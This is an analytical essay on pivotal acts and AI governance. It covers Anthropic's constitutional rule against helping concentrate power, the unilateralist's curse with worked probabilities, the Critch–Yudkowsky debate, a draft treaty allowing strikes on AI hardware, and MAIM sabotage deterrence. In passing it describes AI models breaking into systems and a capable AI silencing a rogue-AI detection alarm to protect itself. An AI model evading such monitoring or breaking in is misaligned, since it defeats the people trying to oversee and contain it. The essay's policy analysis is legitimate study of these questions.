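An AI that stayed within its proper authority might refuse to carry out a pivotal act. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes the constitution's instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It also counts a global takeover by people using AI among the most catastrophic outcomes, and says its own employees might attempt one.

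Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* makes it Claude's first priority not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. Anthropic says this does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic. Claude can decline to take part in something, but it should not resist if the people properly responsible for it tell it to stop. Anthropic wants Claude to respect oversight, and to keep to a short list of absolute rules, even when someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. This matters because a developer planning a pivotal act would have an unusually persuasive argument for it, which is that everyone may die if the AI refuses.

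A model that followed this document would therefore refuse to help Anthropic seize power illegitimately. Whether it would refuse to help with a pivotal act depends on what counts as illegitimate. A company that secretly disabled its rivals' computers would have no authority to do so. A government enforcing a treaty, under the supervision of courts and a legislature, would have a much better claim to legitimacy. So the rule is a serious obstacle for a developer acting alone, but it might not hinder a lawful international ban.

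OpenAI's published principles give its models less reason to refuse the company itself. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let its models be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Some attempts to seize power would clearly break that promise, but it concerns what OpenAI will do, whereas Anthropic's rule covers what the model should do if its own developer misbehaves.

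OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives priority to the company's instructions, then to those of outside developers, then to those of users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would make the company the judge of moral questions on a very broad scale. The August 2026 changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters, such as how models should talk to teenagers. A model trained on these principles might still refuse to attack a rival, for instance because it had learned to refuse cyberattacks in general, but it would have less reason to be suspicious of an order from OpenAI.

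Even Anthropic's rule would not stop a determined developer. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its main, publicly available models, and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. It also admits that Claude may not always behave as the document intends. Anthropic can also change the text by itself, whereas a national constitution limits a government partly because the government cannot rewrite it alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, because the document will need correcting. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) warn in *The Code Is Not the Law* that the language of constitutions can obscure who has power over the model.

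The rule would still make a secret plan harder, because the developer would have to train a version of the model without the rule. That would take time and skilled staff, any of whom might object or warn someone outside. The new version might also be harder to trust. Anthropic reports that training a model in even quite narrow behaviour often changes how it behaves more broadly. A model that had learned to ignore questions of legitimacy when its developer gave the orders might become less careful about other limits on its authority.

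One objection is that such a rule could be dangerous in an emergency. If the first developer to build a superintelligence will inevitably control the future, an AI that refuses to help a careful developer may leave control to a reckless one. This could happen, but the objection assumes that one developer must win and that the developer giving the orders is the careful one. The AI would have trouble checking either assumption, and a reckless developer would make the same claims. An AI that accepted these claims from its own developer would also be more useful to a thief who stole it or an executive who wanted power for its own sake.

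## Why separate judgments lead to too much unilateral action

When several developers or governments could each take a drastic action alone, one of them may well act when it shouldn't, even if all of them are careful and mean well. Each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate its value, and the party with the highest estimate acts, whatever the others think. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

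One example is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### A worked example

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each of N parties sees V plus a random error, and acts if the result is above zero. When V is negative, the chance that at least one party acts is

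1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the chance that a party's error is smaller than x.

Suppose V is −1, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. A single party acts wrongly only if its error is above 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five parties, the chance that at least one acts is about 58%, and with ten it is about 82%.

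If three of the five parties must agree before anyone acts, the harmful action goes ahead only about 3% of the time. The table compares this rule with others and shows how often each blocks a good action with a true value of +1.

| How five parties decide | Harmful action goes ahead (independent errors) | Harmful action goes ahead (half the error variance shared) | Good action blocked (independent errors) |
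|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 41% | 0.01% |
| One chosen party decides | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 11% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 1.5% | 58% |

In the column for shared errors, half the variance in each party's error comes from something that misleads them all, such as a faulty report. This makes the curse milder, because parties that make the same mistakes behave more like a single party. But it also makes votes and averages less useful, because the same error can mislead a majority. If the parties shared all their errors, the harmful action would go ahead 16% of the time under every rule in the table. AI developers read much of the same research, so a vote among them would probably be less reliable than a vote among the same number of parties with independent errors.

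All these figures depend on errors being random. If the parties are biased towards acting, even a single party may be likely to act wrongly.

### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to counter the curse. The most obvious is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But talking takes time, the parties may not know who else could act, and the information may be dangerous to share. If a developer told its rivals how it could disable their computers, they would learn what to defend. People also often still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

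Discussion can make a group's judgment worse if people fall in with the majority, because someone who repeats the prevailing view adds no evidence of their own. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), which models how beliefs spread among scientists, finds that conformity is sometimes bad for scientific belief.

Parties that can't talk to each other can still adjust their own estimates. A sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth, because whoever wins the auction has probably overestimated its value. Similarly, a party considering a drastic action should ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else's estimate is lower, since its own decision makes a difference only in that case.

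The paper works out how cautious each party should be when the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If four parties follow this rule, an action with a true value of −1 goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%. An action with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

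When each party has only a yes-or-no signal, it may do best to ignore some of the favourable signals at random. Suppose any of five parties can act alone, and each has a test that is right 75% of the time. If they act on every favourable result, 76% of bad actions go ahead. If each acts on a random two in five favourable results, 41% of bad actions go ahead and 83% of good ones still do. Few governments would openly decide such a question at random. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people can seldom do such calculations, partly because they can rarely put a single number on an action's value.

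Their third remedy is to let a procedure decide. Each party keeps its own opinion but does not act on it alone, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary procedure helps. If only the tallest of five parties may act, the chance of a wrong action falls from 58% to 16%, though the parties would be unlikely to accept such a rule. More realistically, they could follow existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone, or hold a majority vote. If the parties could not communicate, each could imagine how the vote would go and act accordingly.

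In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists set a precedent by agreeing to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks together. They kept to this agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. National laws are less helpful against a worldwide danger, because the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

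Someone also has to decide who may vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some parties lack the means to act only because they thought the action was a bad idea. A vote on superintelligence among the companies able to build it would therefore leave out everyone who had stayed away because of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the action would affect, and refusing one to any party that intends to go ahead whatever the result, but they don't settle either question.

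### The principle of conformity

The three remedies are ways of following what Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity. It applies to anyone acting for the common good when several parties can each take or block an action regardless of the others. Such a party should make itself less likely to act or block alone, to the point where the group could expect to act neither too often nor too rarely if everyone followed the same policy. The principle does not require unanimity or forbid every unilateral act.

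Its benefits depend on most parties following it. If one of the five parties in the example gives up acting alone and the other four carry on as before, the chance of a wrong action falls only from 58% to 50%.

Another assumption of the model is that an action has the same value whoever takes it. This may be false of building superintelligence, if one developer is much more careful than the rest. It may also be false of stopping AI projects, since a country might accept international inspectors but resist a rival's army. But a developer could also misjudge how careful it is, so it can't escape the curse just by claiming to be an exception.

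### Whether the curse matters in practice

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions already deal with many cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, which is meant to catch such problems. Many cities could afford to start cooling the planet with sulphate particles, but he doubts that any would do so over the world's objections, because countries are used to negotiating such issues.

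He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. People have little data on rare disasters, so their estimates depend on their theories and vary widely. If the standard deviation of the errors in the example rose from 1 to 2, the chance that at least one of five parties acted wrongly would rise from 58% to 84%. AI experts disagree about the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about AI able to outperform people at every task. Of those who replied, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

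History gives the principle of conformity little support, as the paper admits. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied the opinion of their time. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) find it embarrassing that the principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. Both versions also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak.

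*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds a general objection on this admission. Its other examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The post argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already stop people from acting alone, so a further rule favouring deference would only slow progress. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that people may already conform about as much as the curse requires.

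Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, or that humanity may have been lucky. They also suggest that the curse may have done good by offsetting too much deference to authority. If so, the principle could do harm wherever people are still too deferential. The leading AI developers are hardly too deferential. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, yet his company builds advanced AI.

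The historical examples are also poor guides to drastic action against AI projects. Schindler and Tubman defied governments that were not pursuing the common good, and the people they rescued would have voted for what they did. Petrov's decision helped avoid an attack. The historical record also could not include a unilateral act that ended humanity, because nobody would have survived to record it. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later. By contrast, an invention that could end humanity affects more than the timing of events.

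### When any party can block a needed action

The curse can also block good actions. If all five parties must agree, the most pessimistic one decides, and an action with a true value of +1 is blocked 58% of the time. The United Nations Security Council has this problem because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues treat such blocking as part of the curse, so under their principle, a party should be reluctant to veto alone as well as to act alone.

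*EA and the current funding situation*, an essay on the effective altruism movement, calls this the "bureaucrat's curse". Its author has seen people hesitate over worthwhile plans because one adviser objected strongly and going ahead felt irresponsible. The harmful projects its author had heard of mostly came from people who wanted power or didn't care what others thought. If the same is true of AI, the principle of conformity would mainly restrain people who already take others' objections seriously.

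If an international halt to AI development required every major power's consent, the one least worried about the danger could easily block it and keep all the others building. In the example, a majority vote would reduce the chance of rejecting a good proposal from 58% to 3%, but an outvoted country might ignore the result. A Security Council veto also doesn't physically prevent anyone from acting, so if the Council were deadlocked over a dangerous AI project, the state most willing to use force might do so without its approval.

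### Building is also a unilateral act

People often use the curse to argue against stopping AI projects by force, but it also applies to building them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. The paper cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Most of them probably lack the chips to build a superintelligence. But if each had even a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to build a dangerous system and succeeding, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one would do so.

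The curse may well be stronger for building a dangerous system than for stopping one, because more parties could probably build one than could shut down every rival. With ten possible builders and two parties able to intervene, the example gives an 82% chance that someone wrongly builds and a 29% chance that someone wrongly intervenes. This would change if sabotage became easy. If any of a dozen states could wreck any project, the most pessimistic one would decide for everyone and might destroy safe projects.

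Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse for irreversible actions. This counts against building a superintelligence and also against starting a war to prevent one. It counts much less against a temporary pause, which those who imposed it could lift if they turned out to be wrong.

Builders often reply that someone else would go ahead without them. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, has given this reason for taking part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines this reasoning with a mathematical model of a race between two developers. In the model, the worse a developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to race, if it believes its own system would be safer than its rival's.

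Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it wins the race and 30% if its rival wins. Winning then seems to reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, which matters more the worse the catastrophe would be. The rival may believe the same about itself. They can't both be right, but both will race, and their haste may make both systems more dangerous. The paper treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but pooling their estimates of the danger might not be enough to stop the race. Each side would also need good evidence that the other had stopped.

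## One developer acting alone, or many parties acting together

Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that a developer that plans to shut down its rivals by force may do harm long before it acts. The online debate that followed covers most of the arguments for and against leaving such action to a single company.

### What the intention alone would do

Critch imagines an organisation that aims to use advanced AI to shut down every other advanced AI project by force. He counts as force anything that violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. Hacking competitors' computers would qualify, and so would mass machine-written propaganda that got their projects closed by legal means.

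An organisation planning to act alone would run into trouble as soon as it began hiring. It would need staff who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and such people would find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions and would come to distrust each other. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well, and recruits who questioned the plan would start to look like potential traitors. If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves or shut the team down.

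The plan would probably leak to competitors, because staff change jobs and talk. Competitors would then see themselves in a race that only one of them could win, and some might fear for their physical safety. Critch expects them to become more desperate and take more risks. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that even the organisation's chief executive would have reason to worry, because an employee willing to break into another company for the greater good might one day, for the same reason, walk out with the AI on a thumb drive.

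Critch offers no data for this prediction about how people would behave. One reader replied that developers already have so many reasons to race that one more would hardly matter. That is a fair point about commercial competition, but fear of attack is a different motive. A company worried about losing customers can still spend another month on safety tests. If it expects a rival to destroy its computers, it has a strong reason to hurry and to hide its work.

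### Who should hold emergency powers

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware quickly, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that need no nuclear explosion. People could use them against an AI that had leaked onto the internet, or against an irresponsible country that was building one unsafely. But he objects to AI developers planning and building these capabilities.

He accepts the danger from later projects. But he thinks a developer that reached surprising capabilities could show them to influential outsiders who had doubted such capabilities were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation, and the developer would not have to do all the work or make all the judgments itself.

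Yudkowsky replied that even the emergency capabilities sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be far simpler. Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make viruses more infectious or deadly. Critch answered that he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but that giving up on mainstream institutions was unproductive.

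John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had already used the same example. He wrote that governments still had not banned gain-of-function research, even though they had plenty of ideas for regulating it and had seen frightening demonstrations of it. He considered it an easier case than AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no giant industry depends on the experiments. Another commenter thought the comparison might be unfair, because a new virus threatens individual people more than it threatens governments, while an AI that could visibly overthrow a government might get officials' attention.

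About a year later Wentworth conceded that events had somewhat weakened his view, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research. The bills of 2026 weaken it a little more. Sanders's bill was a response to the summer's break-ins by AI models, which is roughly the mechanism Critch described, except that the demonstrations were accidental. But neither Britain nor the United States has passed a ban, so Wentworth's main doubt still stands.

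### Comparing the chances of success

Wentworth also thought Critch had asked the wrong question. He argued that listing the problems with acting alone does not show that acting together would work better, and that the two aims should be compared by how much each would reduce the chance of human extinction. He believed that a single organisation was several orders of magnitude more likely to carry out a pivotal act than the world's governments were to do so jointly, even after allowing for how rivals would react. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the intentions that had to come before it.

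Wentworth's question is the right one, but relative chances of success do not answer it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if nobody intervenes, and a developer's plan has a 10% chance of removing it entirely. With no side effects, the plan cuts the risk to 36%. If the plan also scares rivals into rushing, so that the risk is 45% whenever it fails, the overall risk is 40.5%, slightly worse than with no plan. With the same side effect but a 50% chance of success, the overall risk would be 22.5%, and the plan would look very good.

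A plan can be a hundred times more likely to succeed than a treaty and still be a bad idea. If it has only a 1% chance of success, a rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the risk is enough to cancel its benefit. Rivals' fear raises that risk whenever the plan fails, but Wentworth's estimate covers only whether the plan succeeds.

Feasibility also depends on how long the delay must last. A single strike may well be easier than a treaty, but a lasting delay would require policing the world's chip factories against the will of every government. The reader who asked what a team would do after melting the GPUs doubted that this would be easier than persuading those governments.

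Some readers proposed compromises. One suggested that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that found itself able to carry one out should do so. This would do little to calm rivals, who would still have to fear any team that came close to having that ability. Another reader proposed that a developer should build a safe AI, ask governments to act, and shut down other projects itself only if governments refused. This reader admitted that the developer might turn to the fallback so early that it became the whole plan.

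### Whether people should discuss such acts at all

Critch wrote partly to discourage people from advocating forcible shutdowns, or joking about them in ways that might frighten others. A defender of pivotal acts thought this was dangerous, because even someone who believes such an act will probably be unnecessary might see a 10% chance that humanity will need one. If the subject becomes shameful, nobody will prepare for that case, and a team that has to act will have to improvise without the decades of open analysis it could have had.

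The defender also pointed out that a policy can make an organisation less likely to cause a disaster while making a disaster more likely overall. The defender gave the example of the American drug regulator blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the risk of harm from a test, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Extra committees and delays might similarly keep the most careful AI developer from making a mistake, but leave it too slow to affect whether a disaster happens.

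Having people other than developers study the emergency options would answer much of this objection. Governments and universities study nuclear war, and people don't fear that the researchers will start one. The harms Critch describes come from an organisation that is able to attack its rivals and intends to. A research institute that compared emergency options would cause little fear of an attack, and a government could use its work if needed.

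Another commenter complained that the search for pivotal acts draws attention to sudden, decisive moves and away from gradual ones. The commenter gave the example of a process with a good chance of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, in which no single step would be pivotal. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, similarly argued in 2022 that no particular act needs to be pivotal. He expected aligned AI systems to reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, producing convincing evidence of the risk, and taking up opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise use to grow.

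Christiano's approach depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. Scher and his co-authors doubt that they can, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, are cheap to use and very hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may in computer security, attackers could for a time use AI to exploit weaknesses that nobody has repaired. Christiano's approach would lower the risk in most cases but might not stop one reckless project.

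### Pivotal processes and the "AI immune system"

Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of direction, but he does not want one organisation or one AI to bring it about alone. His example of a good outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of non-nuclear pulse emitters physically disables any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI.

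If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. If many states and companies each contributed a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory, it would be a pivotal process, even if the equipment were identical. Critch thinks the process would be safer because it could proceed in pieces without changing the whole world at once, and easier because it would alarm fewer people and would not require a staff of would-be saboteurs. He does not claim that the immune system would be enough to protect humanity, or that countries will manage to cooperate on it.

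Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought the proposal implied a global dictatorship. He said he chose the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

He is right that Critch leaves out the countries that refuse, and they are the hardest part of the problem. But "dictatorship" is too strong a word. Each country could run the emitters on its own soil under its own laws, as it does its fire service. That would involve no world ruler, though it would leave gaps wherever a government declined to take part.

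Commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* also raised practical problems. One asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia. Firing at equipment there without permission would be an attack on a nuclear power. Another argued that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, which would make it vulnerable to hacking. A capable AI might silence the alarm just long enough to protect itself.

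False alarms would be a problem even without an adversary. If the network checked 10,000 data centres every day and wrongly raised the alarm only once in a million checks, it would still wreck three or four harmless data centres a year. Countries would probably insist that a person confirm each alarm, but a fast-moving AI might act before the person had done so.

### A treaty to halt development

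Scher and his co-authors drafted the most detailed plan for collective action, a halt agreement, and presented a shorter version at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's 2026 conference. Like Critch's pivotal process, it relies on many countries acting, starting with small steps such as joint declarations and exchanges of information. Unlike Critch, Scher and his co-authors say openly what should happen to those who refuse.

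The United States and China would lead the agreement as the only initial members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would run the agreement day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
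| Training with more than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could also keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations by mid-2025. The proposal sets the ceiling low, at about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms keep making models more capable with the same number of calculations.

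The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. But ten such sets working together would reach the ceiling in about ten weeks, so the agreement also bars owners from linking small groups of chips and restricts research into training across scattered sites.

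Countries would have 120 days to move larger groups of chips into declared facilities. Inspectors could then watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it honestly. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. Scher and his co-authors think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

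A government that hid a project would be harder to catch than a careless company. The agreement provides for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but both Council members must approve each one, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would therefore have to rely heavily on its own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom member countries would offer asylum. Inspectors could also interview researchers. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, by the authors' estimate, so tracking the most important ones may be feasible.

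*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges the drawbacks of its proposal. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The monitoring could also help authoritarian governments. On this last point, the paper argues that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That is a good argument if superintelligence is near. If it is many decades away, people would live under the monitoring for years to prevent a concentration of power that was not imminent.

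### What the treaty allows against those who refuse

Countries that stayed outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If they still tried to build a superintelligence, they could face sanctions, and then what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware.

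Any single member could take such action against another member or a country that had never joined, without the Executive Council's permission. The acting member would need credible evidence, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Force is meant to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but a member could skip these in an emergency. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government.

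The Council would review each action afterwards, but the draft requires consensus for its proactive decisions and does not bar members from judging their own cases. If a finding of misconduct counts as a proactive decision, the United States could veto a finding that an American strike was unjustified, and China could do the same for its own strikes. The review would do little to restrain the two countries most able to use force, though it might restrain smaller members.

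The conditions for using force are also looser than the draft's definition of superintelligence suggests. The draft defines it as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but also says that anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. A country outside the agreement that trained a model comparable to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, would meet that description. A strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate. A strike against a model of that kind should fail that test, but the attacking country would be the first to apply it.

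A country could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, but only if it first gave up or disabled its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it would be open to attack if it tried to build a superintelligence. These terms are meant to avoid a repeat of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons. A country that joined would therefore permanently give up the option of a superintelligence programme, even if a later government wanted one.

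Yudkowsky had called for something similar two years earlier in a *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He urged governments to shut down all large groups of AI chips, cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improve. He wanted multinational agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. He wrote that if a country outside them was building a large cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that they should accept some risk of nuclear exchange if reducing the risk from large training runs required it.

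Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky asked readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the likelihood that his own policy would cause a nuclear war. The headline is harsher than his argument, since he proposed running some risk of nuclear war, not starting one. But he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, so the headline is not a wild distortion. The objection is serious if striking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is more likely to start a war than the data centre is to produce a superintelligence.

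The halt agreement puts much of Yudkowsky's proposal into treaty language and adds conditions. He would accept an attack on a country for building a cluster. The draft would allow one only with evidence that the cluster's owners meant to build a superintelligence, although unauthorised training above the limits would count as such evidence. The draft also requires milder measures first where there is time. But it makes no exception for countries with nuclear weapons and does not discuss how much risk of nuclear war a strike may carry.

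### Whether a coalition is still acting unilaterally

A coalition that uses force against countries outside it is still acting unilaterally, because those countries never agreed to its rules. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on an effective altruism forum, one commenter defended the article as a call for "international treaties with teeth". Another replied that it went considerably further, since it proposed attacking countries whether or not they had signed a treaty. Members of the halt agreement would promise not to treat a reasonable Protective Action as aggression, but a non-member would have made no such promise and might well retaliate.

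A coalition still treats outsiders better than a lone developer would. Outsiders would know the rules in advance, they could join and keep using AI chips under supervision, and except in an emergency they would have a chance to change course before anyone attacked. (This leaves aside whether international law would accept the attack, and sabotage between states that have no treaty.) But outsiders would have far less say than this suggests. The United States and China, home to only about a fifth of the world's people, could together amend the agreement without any other member's consent.

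Acting through a coalition should also guard against the unilateralist's curse, but the halt agreement loses much of this protection because it lets any member strike alone. In the earlier bell-curve example, a harmful strike goes ahead 29% of the time if either of two countries may act alone, but only 2.5% of the time if both must agree. Each additional member that can strike alone increases the danger. Requiring credible evidence would make members more careful than the parties in the example, but each would still judge that evidence for itself.

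The proposal was probably meant to avoid the opposite mistake, failing to strike when a strike is needed. If both countries must agree, they block a needed strike 29% of the time, compared with 2.5% if either may act. Someone who thinks a single missed project could end humanity would find 29% far too high. Majority voting makes both mistakes rare in the example, so a larger Council that voted this way might do better than either rule. But China and the United States would each have to accept that the others could outvote it, and a vote would take time that a real emergency might not leave.

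Smaller countries might be more willing to accept the coalition's use of force if they had helped decide when it was allowed. The draft invites all members to a review conference every three years and lets them recommend changes at any time, but the Council would not have to adopt their recommendations. Countries that never join would have neither opportunity.

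## Sabotage and preventive strikes between states

Governments can attack each other's AI projects without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that they will if a rival comes close to building a superintelligence. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would use the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google.

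### How MAIM would work

If a state sought sole control of a superintelligence, its rivals would act before the project was finished because they would fear for their survival. If the state kept control of the AI, it could invent weapons that left its rivals defenceless, perhaps even against a nuclear first strike. If it lost control, the AI might kill people everywhere. Assurances would not calm the rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, points out that Russia would hardly rely on an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

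They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. Thousands of AIs working this way might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. Amodei's proposed legal speed limit targets much the same activity.

The responses form a ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is doing.
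2. Covert sabotage that slows the project without revealing who did it.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, as a last resort against the project itself.
5. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting near the bottom gives the rival a chance to back down and shows how seriously the other side takes the matter.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already in this position, whether or not they realize it. Advanced AI depends on huge data centres, which give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Security at most developers is lax, and a few suppliers make the best chips. Spy agencies and military hackers already have the job of watching rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

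Without rules, this situation could lead to panic and badly judged attacks, so the plan includes measures to reduce that risk. Governments would tell each other which activities they would attack and how their response would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that suggested they were preparing to seek dominance. They would also inspect each other's facilities, eventually with the help of AI, to avoid attacking a data centre that only ran chatbots.

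Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A defender replied online that MAIM is both, and conceded that the original paper could have been clearer. The distinction matters because a government could believe that rivals will sabotage each other and still want to make that sabotage harder.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

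The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. MAD allowed a state to keep nuclear weapons as long as it did not use them, whereas under MAIM rivals attack a state to stop it from acquiring the capability at all, even though it may not have harmed anyone.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it, and weapons that would survive to hit back. They find that AI meets none of the seven in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of the conditions are irrelevant because Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not depend on retaliation. Sabotage can stop a project even if its owner never learns who was responsible.

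They are right about that, but prevention makes other conditions harder to meet. A government that wants to prevent a superintelligence has to judge what a project will become, often from incomplete evidence, and act before it is certain, whereas one that threatens retaliation can wait until an attack has happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja also describe MAIM as pre-emption, but strictly, most attacks under it would be preventive. Pre-emptive action responds to an attack that is about to happen, while preventive action responds to a threat that may arise later, and the difference matters in the law of self-defence. A project attacked under MAIM might still need months to produce a superintelligence, and its owner might never use it to attack anyone.

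### Whether a rival could see the threat in time

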